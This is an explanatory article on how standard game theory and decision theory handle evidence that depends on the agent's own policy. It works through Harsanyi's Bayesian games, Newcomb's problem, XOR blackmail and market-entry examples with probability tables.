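# Evidence that depends on the agent's own policy, and why standard game theory struggles with it

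## What do policy, observation and incomplete information mean in game theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Game theory studies the same question for several agents, where each agent's result depends on what the others do. Both usually assume that the world is in some state, which the agent observes imperfectly before acting. They also usually assume that the chance of a misleading observation does not depend on what the agent would do in response.

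In some decision problems, what an agent observes depends on its policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions. This happens, for example, when a good forecaster of the agent's behaviour decides what to show the agent by first working out how it would react. The agent's reasoning then becomes circular, because it needs to know what its evidence means to pick a good policy, but it can't know what the evidence means without knowing its policy. Philosophers have debated a close relative of this difficulty, Newcomb's problem, since 1969. Most of the vocabulary for stating the difficulty comes from the standard theory of games with private information, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968, and from the game trees on which that theory builds.

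### States, policies and game trees

A *state* is a fact about the world that matters to the outcome and that the agent may not know, such as whether it will rain today. An *observation* is what the agent sees before it acts, such as the morning forecast, and an *action* is what it then does, such as taking an umbrella. A *policy*, which game theorists call a strategy, assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy. It includes an instruction for the forecast that did not come, which can matter a good deal when somebody else is trying to anticipate the agent.

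Game theorists draw games with sequential moves as *game trees*. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) describe the usual parts of a game tree in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*. Each branching point belongs either to a player, who picks a branch, or to chance, with a stated probability for each branch. Each path ends in a leaf that lists what every player receives.

A player often does not know exactly where in the tree it is. A poker player who has seen only her own hand could be at any of many points, one for each hand her opponent might hold. A group of points that the player to move cannot tell apart is an *information set*. The same actions must be available at every point in it, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell the points apart. A policy therefore specifies what to do at each information set rather than at each point. *Learning and Steering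 in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) uses the standard names for the two forms of policy. A pure strategy specifies one action at every information set, and a behavioural strategy specifies a probability distribution over the actions there.

*Perfect recall* is the assumption that a player never forgets what it knew or did earlier in the game. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines this precisely using a player's record at each point in the tree, which lists all the actions the player has taken and all the information sets it has passed through to get there. The game has perfect recall if, for every player, any two points in the same information set have the same record. Someone who leaves the house and an hour later cannot remember whether she locked the door violates this condition, because "locked" and "not locked" are now in the same information set but have different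 records.

A player can randomise in two ways, by drawing a complete plan once before the game starts or by drawing an action afresh at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every lottery over complete plans has an equivalent move-by-move lottery if and only if the player has perfect recall. Two lotteries are equivalent here if they reach every point of the game tree with the same probability. So as long as players forget nothing, defining a policy as a set of action probabilities for each observation leaves nothing out.

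### Harsanyi's treatment of incomplete information

Poker is a game of *imperfect* information because the players know the rules and the deck but not all the cards. A game has *incomplete* information when a player lacks part of the description of the game itself. For example, a firm that does not know its competitor's costs does not know what the competitor stands to gain from a price war. Game theorists had made little headway with incomplete information before Harsanyi because it leads to an infinite regress. What the firm should do depends on what it believes about the competitor's payoffs, on what it believes the competitor believes about the firm's payoffs, on what it believes about the competitor's beliefs about those beliefs, and so on.

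In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, Harsanyi (1967) avoided the regress by converting incomplete information into imperfect information.

1. List the possible *types* of each player. A type bundles everything private to the player: its payoffs, its resources, and what it believes about the others.
2. Let chance draw a whole combination of types, one for each player, from a joint probability distribution that all the players know. Harsanyi called this the basic probability distribution, and the usual name today is the common prior. It is fixed before anyone chooses a policy.
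3. Show each player its own type and nothing else.
4. Have each player work out the probabilities of the others' types by Bayes' rule. The probability of a combination of other types, given one's own, is the prior probability of the two together divided by the prior probability of one's own type.
5. Have each player choose the action with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities, given the policies of the other players. This is its *best response*.

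The draws in the second step need not be independent. If firms with low costs tend to operate in regions where other firms also have low costs, a firm can learn something about its competitor's costs from its own, and it makes that inference in the fourth step. A player observes its type, so a policy in this setting is a function from types to actions.

Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each player's policy is a best response to all the others, so no player has a reason to change. Harsanyi (1968) showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part II* that each Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery gives an equilibrium of the original game of incomplete information. The method works only if the players' beliefs could all come from a single prior. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part III* (Harsanyi, 1968) distinguishes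 consistent games, where such a prior exists and is essentially unique, from inconsistent games, where none exists.

### An example: whether to enter a market

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market where a rival already operates. The rival is weak with probability 0.6 and strong with probability 0.4. Entering pays +10 against a weak rival and −10 against a strong one, and staying out pays nothing. Before deciding, the firm receives a consultant's report that reads either "weak" or "strong" and is right 80% of the time, whether the rival is weak or strong. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rival has no decision to make, so the firm's best response is its best action.

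In Harsanyi's terms the rival's type is its strength, and the firm's type is the report in its hands. The prior covers four combinations:

| | Report reads "weak" | Report reads "strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is weak | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Rival is strong | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If the report reads "weak", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.48 / 0.56 = 6/7, or about 86%, that the rival is weak. Entering then has an expected payoff of 10 × 6/7 − 10 × 1/7 = 50/7, about 7.1, so the firm should enter. If the report reads "strong", the probability that the rival is weak is 0.12 / 0.44 = 3/11, or about 27%. Entering then has an expected payoff of 10 × 3/11 − 10 × 8/11 = −50/11, about −4.5, so the firm should stay out.

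These two decisions form a policy, and its value is the average over the two reports: 0.56 × 50/7 + 0.44 × 0 = 4.0. The firm has only four policies that do not randomise, so it is easy to compare them all.

| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Enter only if the report reads "weak" | 4.0 |
| Enter whatever the report reads | 2.0 |
| Stay out whatever the report reads | 0 |
| Enter only if the report reads "strong" | −2.0 |

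Without a report, the firm would do best to enter, with an expected payoff of 2.0, so the consultant's work is worth up to 2.0 to the firm.

### Judging a policy and judging an action

Two methods gave the same answer in the example. The first used the posterior probabilities to compare actions after the report had arrived. The second, shown in the last table, compared whole policies before any report existed. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected payoff as calculated before any report arrives. *Updating* means revising one's probabilities after the observation and then taking the best action according to the revised probabilities.

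The routes agree here because choosing the best action for each report separately also maximises the policy's value. That value is a weighted sum with one term for each report. The weights, 0.56 and 0.44, are the same for all four policies, and the action the firm plans for one report does not affect the other term. Harsanyi states the general result that, in these games, a player who maximises its expected payoff before learning its type also maximises it after learning its type, except perhaps for types with probability zero.

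Even so, Harsanyi did not consider the two standpoints interchangeable. A player always knows its type by the time it chooses, and the earlier standpoint requires the slightly odd fiction that the player exists for a while before it has any costs, resources or beliefs. Harsanyi also warned that solution concepts applied carelessly from the earlier standpoint can give counterintuitive results. Reinhard Selten suggested another model to him, in which each possible type is a separate player and a lottery determines which of them take part. In this model, the entry problem contains two firms, one with a report that reads "weak" and one with a report that reads "strong". Each firm chooses a single action, and nobody chooses the policy as a whole. This difference has no practical importance in the entry problem, but it matters much more once somebody is forecasting the policy.

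### Newcomb's problem and the idea of a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of that sort in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes it as follows. A participant faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The participant may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined the participant, forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was "one box". The participant then has ample time to think, but the contents can no longer change. The forecasts are right with some probability *R*, which is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The participant knows all of this except the forecast itself.

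| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one in either column. But most people who take both leave with $1,000, while most who take one leave with $1 million. Two theories of rational choice differ on which of these facts should guide the decision.

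*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, where each possible outcome is weighted by its probability conditional on the act. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* apply this to a predictor that is right 95% of the time. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy *R* exceeds 0.5005.

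*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several formulations, including David Lewis's. In Lewis's, the agent lists the hypotheses *K* about how the things it cares about depend causally on its present act, and gives each a probability that does not vary with the act. The value of an act *A* is the sum of P(*K*) × U(*K* and *A*) over all *K*, where U is utility. The two hypotheses in Newcomb's problem are that the million is in the box whatever the agent does, and that it is absent whatever the agent does. If the million is there with probability *x*, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*x* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*x* + 1,000, so a follower of CDT takes both for any value of *x*.

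Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the contrast in statistical notation. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who actually do *a*. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*. The two differ whenever the act and the outcome share a cause. In the usual version of the smoking lesion problem, a gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Smokers then have more cancer than non-smokers, so smoking looks bad under EDT and harmless under CDT.

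Neal remarks that fifty-seven years of argument over Newcomb's problem have not produced agreement. One-boxers point to their winnings. Two-boxers reply that the predictor offered those people a better pair of boxes, and that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever it held. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many two-boxers also concede that before the forecast it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition would lead the predictor to supply the million. They think the disposition is worth having even though the act it leads to is a mistake. In the entry problem, following the best policy always means taking the best action.

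A *predictor* is a part of the environment that responds to the agent's policy, whether or not the agent has yet acted on it. It need not be a person or have any special powers. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a simple model of one. An agent takes one box with probability *p*, and a predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads the policy and forecasts "one box" with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). At α = 0.5 this probability is one half whatever the policy, so the predictor is only guessing. At α = 1 it equals *p*, so if the agent one-boxes nine times in ten, the opaque box contains the million nine times in ten, even on the occasions when the agent takes both boxes. Under the prizes above, the policy's expected payoff increases with *p* when α is above 0.5005, so the ex ante optimal policy is to take one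 box every time. Nozick ruled out mixed policies by stipulating that the opaque box is empty if the predictor expects the participant to randomise.

In the original version of Newcomb's problem, the forecast affects what is inside the opaque box but not what the participant sees before choosing. The participant always sees a closed box beside a thousand dollars, and so has a single information set. A policy is therefore one choice, or one probability if the participant randomizes.

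## What exactly is circular when evidence depends on policy?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the same closed box whatever the predictor has forecast. If the forecast instead affects what the agent sees before it acts, the agent has a *policy-dependent observation*, one whose probability, given the state, varies with the agent's policy.

### The circle in symbols

Write *s* for a state, *o* for an observation and π for the policy, so that π(*o*) is the action the policy assigns to *o*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *s* after seeing *o* is

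P(*s* | *o*, π) = P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*, π) / Σ P(*s′*) × P(*o* | *s′*, π),

where the sum runs over all the possible states *s′*. In the entry problem the consultant was right 80% of the time whatever the firm did with the report. P(*o* | *s*, π) was therefore the same for every π, and the firm could work out what the report meant before it thought about what to do.

If P(*o* | *s*, π) does vary with π, the agent can no longer work in this order. It wants π(*o*) to be the action *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*s* | *o*, π) × *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u* is the payoff. To find that action, it needs the posterior P(*s* | *o*, π), but computing the posterior requires π, which includes π(*o*).

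This gets worse in a version of the entry problem where the rival secretly controls the consultant and can forecast the firm's policy perfectly. A weak rival wants the firm to stay out, while a strong rival wants it to enter and lose money. Each picks whichever report will get the response it wants. If both reports would get the same response, the rival leaves the consultant alone, and the report is right 80% of the time, as before.

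| Firm's policy | Accuracy of the report under that policy | Best policy given that accuracy | Expected payoff of the firm's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter only if the report reads "weak" | Always wrong | Enter only if it reads "strong" | −4.0 |
| Enter only if the report reads "strong" | Always right | Enter only if it reads "weak" | −4.0 |
| Enter whatever the report reads | Right 80% of the time | Enter only if it reads "weak" | 2.0 |
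| Stay out whatever the report reads | Right 80% of the time | Enter only if it reads "weak" | 0 |

The first and third columns don't match in any row. The report is false if the firm trusts it and true if the firm does the opposite of what it suggests. The firm can still fill in the last column, since each policy, once fixed, gives ordinary probabilities for everything that follows. The best policy is to enter regardless of the report. But if a firm with that policy reads "strong", it will calculate, as in the original problem, that entering has an expected payoff of about −4.5. If it then stays out, its policy was the one in the first row all along.

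### XOR blackmail

A simpler case from the philosophical literature is "Evidential Blackmail", introduced in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). An automated stock trader believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code and can predict it perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real, and may then send a message asking for $100 million. A later and more familiar version, called XOR blackmail, is about termites. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two".

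*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describe the following problem in nearly the same words. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains all this. Neither paper specifies the probability of termites, so the arithmetic here assumes 1%.

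| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

The same letter proves opposite conclusions about termites, depending on whether its reader would pay. Someone who would pay receives it only if the house is sound, so Bayes' rule gives her a probability of termites of 0.01 × 0 / (0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1) = 0. Someone who would refuse receives it only if the house has termites, so the probability is 0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0) = 1.

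The reader can also choose at random. Suppose she would pay with probability *q*, and the predictor foresees the outcome of her random choice. The letter then arrives with probability 1 − *q* if there are termites and *q* if there are none.

| Probability of paying, *q* | Probability of termites, given the letter | Expected loss before any letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $10,000 |
| 1% | 50% | $10,009.90 |
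| 50% | 1% | $10,495 |
| 100% | 0% | $10,990 |

The reader's choice of *q* determines what the letter indicates, anywhere from certain termites to certainly none. The lecture notes *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023) consider a reader who tosses a fair coin and whose house has a 10% chance of termites. The letter is equally likely to arrive with or without termites, so her probability of termites stays at 10% after she reads it.

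The last column is not ambiguous in this way. The termites cost everyone 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average, and a person who always pays loses another 0.99 × $1,000 = $990, for a total of $10,990. Levinstein and Soares's formula would make that total $11,000, because it includes the $1,000 even when there are termites and no letter comes, but the ranking is the same. The gap is much larger with the stock trader's figures, at $100.2 million for a trader that pays and $0.6 million for one that refuses.

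In the entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail", which usually means something else. The sender makes no threat and states in the letter that she did not put the termites there.

### Why a follower of EDT pays and a follower of CDT refuses

An agent who follows EDT conditions on having received the letter as well as on her act. Given the letter, she is certain to have termites if she refuses to pay and certain not to if she pays. She therefore pays, since she expects to lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing.

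A follower of CDT reasons that the termites are either already there or not, so she uses the same probability of termites, *x*, for both acts. Paying has an expected cost of 1,000,000*x* + 1,000 and refusing has an expected cost of 1,000,000*x*, so she refuses. Luckily, she never has to find *x*, which depends on her policy. The firm with the scheming rival does have to find the probability that the rival is weak, because its better action changes with that probability.

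Followers of EDT can reply that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so paying seems better. But whether someone receives the letter depends partly on their policy. Out of 10,000 homeowners who would pay, 9,900 receive the letter and pay, while the other 100 have termites and receive no letter. Out of 10,000 who would refuse, 100 receive the letter, and all of them have termites. Each group has 100 infested houses, so a policy of paying changes who receives the letter but doesn't prevent termites.

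Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two proposed refinements of EDT don't help the agent avoid paying. The first, the "tickle defence", holds that an agent who already knows her own inclinations should learn nothing further about the world from her act. The second, ratification, permits only acts that still look best on the supposition that she has decided on them. But even an agent who knows she is going to pay still finds that refusing, together with the letter, would imply termites. She avoids paying only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, in which case she can't condition on it.

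Levinstein and Soares consider the case fatal to EDT, though they allow that some readers will be tempted to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, are a little more cautious. They agree that the case supports David Lewis's old charge that EDT recommends "managing the news", but they prefer a counterexample without an exotic predictor. The case also raises a problem for CDT. A woman who has refused to pay and reasons as CDT does must say that, had she paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there. But then, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a predictor who never errs would have erred. They think CDT gives the right answer here for a bad reason.

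### Past actions, other players' expectations, and the policy itself

What people see depends on what they do. Much of this dependence is harmless, and it helps to distinguish three forms of it.

**Past actions.** A doctor who gives a drug and then sees the patient's temperature fall must allow for the drug's effect, but she does not need to know what she would have done if the temperature had been different. *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Malikopoulos, 2022) gives the general result for control systems, such as automated vehicles at a junction without traffic lights. If the controller has perfect recall, its record already includes the action it took, so its later probabilities for the state depend on that action and not on the strategy that selected it.

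An agent who forgets his past actions may have to rely on his policy instead to interpret his evidence. In the counterexample that Isaacs and Levinstein prefer, captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner, and a light then flashes in his cell. It is red with probability 90% if he will be tortured and 10% if he won't. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in the next round, after which the captors erase his memory of the choice. There are two rounds, and he is sure that he always responds to red in the same way. If he is not the sort to pay, red means a 90% chance of torture. If he is, the red light may be his own doing, and Isaacs and Levinstein put the chance somewhere between 50% and 90%. They concede that one disputed view about self-locating belief would remove the difference.

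**Other players' expectations.** Employers may treat a degree as a sign of ability. How good a sign it is depends on which workers choose to get one, and that depends in turn on how employers treat degrees. Game theorists analyze such cases using *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a combination of strategies and beliefs in which every strategy is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos call this requirement cyclical in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015), and they know of no general algorithm that breaks it into smaller steps. Some models remove the circularity by assumption. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012), for instance, assumes that the beliefs players form from their common information do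 not depend on the strategies they used earlier.

The reasoning here is circular too, but the circle involves several people. An employer needs to know the workers' strategy, and she holds it fixed while she considers changing her own. *Translucent Players* (2016) points out that the standard definition of a best response assumes that a player's beliefs about the others stay the same when she considers switching strategies. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) calls such players "opaque" and studies what happens when they are not. In its example, two firms each consider suing the other for a small gain *r*. Being sued costs a much larger amount *p*. If a firm's plan to sue leaks with probability ε, and the other firm would respond by suing as well, then suing does not pay when *p*ε is greater than *r*.

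**The policy at the observation in question.** In XOR blackmail, the letter's arrival depends on what the reader would do on receiving it. She has not yet responded when the letter is sent, and she never will if it doesn't arrive. In symbols, P(*o* | *s*, π) varies with π(*o*). The same is true of a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the participant sees whether the million is there before choosing.

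The firm's payoff against the scheming rival depends on whether the rival reads the firm's policy or only has an expectation about it. Suppose the rival can't read the policy but expects the firm to enter when the report is "weak". A weak rival then arranges a "strong" report, and a strong rival arranges a "weak" one. A firm that guesses this can enter only on "strong" and earn 0.6 × 10 = 6.0. If the rival does read the policy, the same switch also changes the reports, and the firm gets −4.0.

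This section is only about observations that depend on what the agent's policy prescribes in response to them. This dependence does not require anything to run backwards in time. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the policy and the action as separate variables, with a chain of arrows running from the policy to the forecast, then through what the agent sees to the action. The diagram has no loop; one appears only when an agent tries to settle on a policy by first asking what its evidence means.

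### A third kind of node in the game tree

An ordinary game tree has only player nodes and chance nodes with fixed probabilities, so it cannot represent such a forecast. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AlephNeil (2010) proposed adding a third kind of node, where the branch taken depends on the player's strategy for a particular information set, whether or not the player has carried it out yet. AlephNeil pictures these nodes as "telepathic robots", which see into the player's mind but have no aims of their own and respond mechanically.

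XOR blackmail makes a small tree of this type.

1. Chance decides whether the house has termites, with probabilities of 1% and 99%.
2. On either branch comes a strategy-dependent node. If there are termites, it leads to "letter" when the homeowner's strategy is to refuse and to "no letter" when it is to pay. If there are no termites, it does the reverse.
3. The two points with a letter form a single information set, where the homeowner pays or refuses.

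If she does not randomise, only one of the two points in her information set can ever occur, and her strategy determines which.

AlephNeil uses the new node to mark where ordinary updating stops working. In a game with only player and chance nodes, a player who forgets nothing can calculate, at any information set she reaches, how likely her observation is in each state, up to a constant factor, so she can solve the game backwards from the end, updating as she goes. If the game has a strategy-dependent node, she can't calculate those likelihoods until she has a strategy. AlephNeil argues that once the strategy is "set in stone", questions about probability have definite answers again. Commenters on the post disputed this for players who may be at one of several indistinguishable points, but it holds for XOR blackmail, where knowing the recipient's policy settles what the letter means.

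Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give a more recent and general model in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They call the parts of the environment that respond to the agent's policy *dependants*. Each has a *dependence function* *F*, which turns the agent's policy into the dependant's policy. For a Newcomb predictor with 75% accuracy, *F*(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent takes one box. If *F*(*p*) = *p*, the dependant behaves exactly like a copy of the agent. AlephNeil had already suggested redrawing strategy-dependent nodes as further choices by the player. *F* can also be nonlinear. For example, if the agent cooperates with probability *p*, a hesitant twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³, so the twin might cooperate or defect even when the agent's choice is certain. The basic model leaves out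 observations and gives the agent the same policy in every state, so it covers the forecast in XOR blackmail more directly than the letter.

Neither model determines which correlations should be given such a node. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, one could draw the gene as a node that depends on the smoker's strategy, but AlephNeil draws it as plain chance. On this account, a gene that makes people choose to smoke has set part of their decision procedure before they have any control over it. The decision theory that the post explains has the agent choose the whole procedure afresh, including any part set in advance, which removes the supposed correlation between the gene and the choice. One commenter, who otherwise praised the post, thought that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating". Whoever draws the tree has to decide beforehand whether a correlation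 comes from something that responds to the policy, and that decision can determine which action comes out best.

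## Why does standard game theory normally escape the circle, and where does it fail?

Game theorists seldom have to make that decision, because in an ordinary game tree the odds of chance events don't depend on the players' strategies. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, include the probabilities at every chance node in the definition of the game, along with the players and payoffs, and define strategies only afterwards. The usual device is a "nature" player who follows a fixed strategy. Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, replaces it with a single lottery at the start, whose result the players learn gradually. With either device, this independence normally lets an agent interpret its evidence first and choose its policy afterwards.

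### One term for each observation

Suppose that P(*o* | *s*) is the same for every policy and that the payoff depends only on the state and the action. The expected payoff of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*) × *u*(*s*, π(*o*)),

where the sum runs over every combination of a state and an observation. The order of addition doesn't matter, so one can collect everything that concerns a single observation *o* into one term:

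V(π) = Σ T(*o*, π(*o*)), with T(*o*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*) × *u*(*s*, *a*).

The outer sum now runs over observations, and the sum inside T runs over states. The policy affects the term for *o* only through π(*o*), the action it assigns to *o*. Changing the response to one observation leaves the other terms unchanged, so the agent maximizes the total by maximizing each term separately.

Bayes' rule connects this to updating. Since P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*) equals P(*o*) × P(*s* | *o*),

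T(*o*, *a*) = P(*o*) × Σ P(*s* | *o*) × *u*(*s*, *a*).

The sum on the right is the expected payoff of *a* under the revised probabilities. P(*o*) is the same for every action, so if it is positive, multiplying by it cannot change which action is best. An agent that waits for its observation, updates and takes the best action therefore follows the ex ante optimal policy. If P(*o*) is zero, the term is zero for every action, which is why Harsanyi had to make an exception for types with probability zero.

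In the entry problem, with the honest consultant, the terms are as follows.

| | Enter | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Report reads "weak" | 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4.0 | 0 |
| Report reads "strong" | 0.12 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = −2.0 | 0 |

A policy picks one entry from each row. Picking the larger entry each time gives 4.0 + 0 = 4.0, and the other three combinations give 2.0, 0 and −2.0, the same values found earlier by evaluating each policy separately. The work saved grows quickly with the number of observations. If the consultant could write ten different reports, the firm would need to fill in only 20 entries instead of comparing 1,024 policies.

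Randomising can't improve on this, because a random choice earns an average of the entries in its row. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) proves the same for decisions with many moves, following a 1957 result by John Isbell. If the agent never passes through the same information set twice, some policy without randomisation is at least as good as any policy that randomises.

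### Why a player's own strategy drops out of its beliefs

When a player moves several times, what it sees later can depend on what it did earlier, so its strategy seems to affect its evidence. In *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) work through the algebra that removes this dependence. The paper is about learning to play poker, but this part of the argument applies to any game with perfect recall.

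The probability of reaching a point *h* in the tree is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the way there. One can split the product into a factor for the player's own moves and a factor for everyone else's, including chance:

P(*h*) = own(*h*) × rest(*h*).

At an information set *I*, Bayes' rule gives the player's belief that it is at *h* rather than at some other point in *I*:

P(*h* | *I*) = own(*h*) × rest(*h*) / Σ own(*h′*) × rest(*h′*),

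where the sum runs over all the points *h′* in *I*. Under perfect recall the player has the same record at every point in *I*, so its strategy gave its past actions the same probabilities along every path, and own(*h*) is the same number throughout *I*. It cancels, which leaves

P(*h* | *I*) = rest(*h*) / Σ rest(*h′*).

Suppose the firm in the entry problem hires its usual consultant with probability *c* and otherwise hires a cheap one who always writes "weak". If the usual consultant's report reads "weak", the probability of a weak rival is 0.48*c* / (0.48*c* + 0.08*c*) = 6/7, so the firm can ignore *c*. If the firm has lost the paperwork and doesn't know which consultant wrote the report, the probability is 86% for *c* = 1, 69% for *c* = 0.5 and 60% for *c* = 0. The firm then has to know its own hiring policy to interpret the report, much like the prisoner whose captors erased his memory.

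Malikopoulos adds that in control systems, the rule for updating beliefs does not contain the strategy either, so a controller can update its beliefs step by step. Piccione and Rubinstein state what this means for planning. They call a strategy time consistent if, at every information set it reaches, no other way of continuing has a higher expected payoff. With perfect recall, a single decision-maker's strategy is time consistent if and only if it is ex ante optimal. The decision-maker can test a plan by changing one action at a time, because if no single change helps at any information set, no combination of changes does.

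### Beliefs about other players

Other players' strategies do not cancel, because they belong to the factor rest(*h*), which can differ from point to point. A player therefore has to know or guess those strategies to interpret what it sees.

Hammond and colleagues call one decision strategically relevant to another if the best rule for the second can depend on the rule used for the first. In their version of the employer and degree example, workers are naturally hard-working or naturally lazy, and university is harder for the lazy. The worker's decision and the company's are each strategically relevant to the other, so one cannot solve either of them first.

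The two can be solved together. Suppose 40% of workers are hard-working and the rest are lazy. A job is worth 2 to a worker, and getting a degree reduces a worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 3 if they are lazy. The company gains 1 from hiring a hard-working person, loses 1 from hiring a lazy one, and gets 0 if it rejects the applicant. If only hard-working people get degrees, the company knows that graduates are hard-working and everyone else is lazy, so it hires only graduates. Given that hiring rule, a hard-working person gains 2 − 1 = 1 by getting a degree, while a lazy one would lose 3 − 2 = 1. Nobody would gain by changing what they do, and the company's beliefs match the workers' behavior.

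Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs an explicit part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium specifies a strategy for every player and a belief at every information set, including those that play never reaches. Beliefs at unreached sets matter in the hiring example, which has another equilibrium where nobody studies. The company then expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from hiring an applicant, so it rejects them all. Since there are no graduates, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for the chance that a graduate is hard-working. If the company would still put that chance at 40%, it would reject graduates too, and studying would waste money. Kreps and Wilson allow only beliefs that are limits of those Bayes' rule gives when every action has a small positive probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. The 40% belief is allowed because both kinds of worker might get a degree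 by mistake equally often.

This circle can have several solutions, but Kreps and Wilson showed that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) notes that sequential equilibrium is not defined without perfect recall. Sequential equilibrium is also stricter than Nash equilibrium, which only rules out changes of strategy that look profitable at the beginning of the game (*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, 2015).

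The company's belief about a graduate depends on the workers' strategy but not on the company's own strategy. Once the workers' strategy is given, P(degree | hard-working) is a fixed number, and the company can deal with graduates and non-graduates separately, just as the firm dealt with its two reports. An equilibrium combines ordinary decision problems, one for each player, and no player has to consider how its evidence depends on its own policy.

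### What goes wrong when the policy enters the probabilities

With a policy-dependent observation, P(*o* | *s*) becomes P(*o* | *s*, π), and the value of a policy becomes

V(π) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*, π) × *u*(*s*, π(*o*)).

One can still collect the sum into one term per observation. But the term for *o* may now contain the whole policy and not just π(*o*). The scheming rival, who reads the firm's policy and then controls the consultant's report, gives these terms:

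| Firm's policy | Term for "weak" | Term for "strong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter only if the report reads "weak" | −4.0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Enter only if the report reads "strong" | 0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Enter whatever the report reads | 4.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stay out whatever the report reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that enters only when the report is "weak" and a firm that always enters will both enter on "weak". But that report contributes −4.0 to the first policy's payoff and +4.0 to the second's, because their different plans for "strong" lead the rival to send different reports. The firm can therefore no longer fill in a table with one entry for each report and action.

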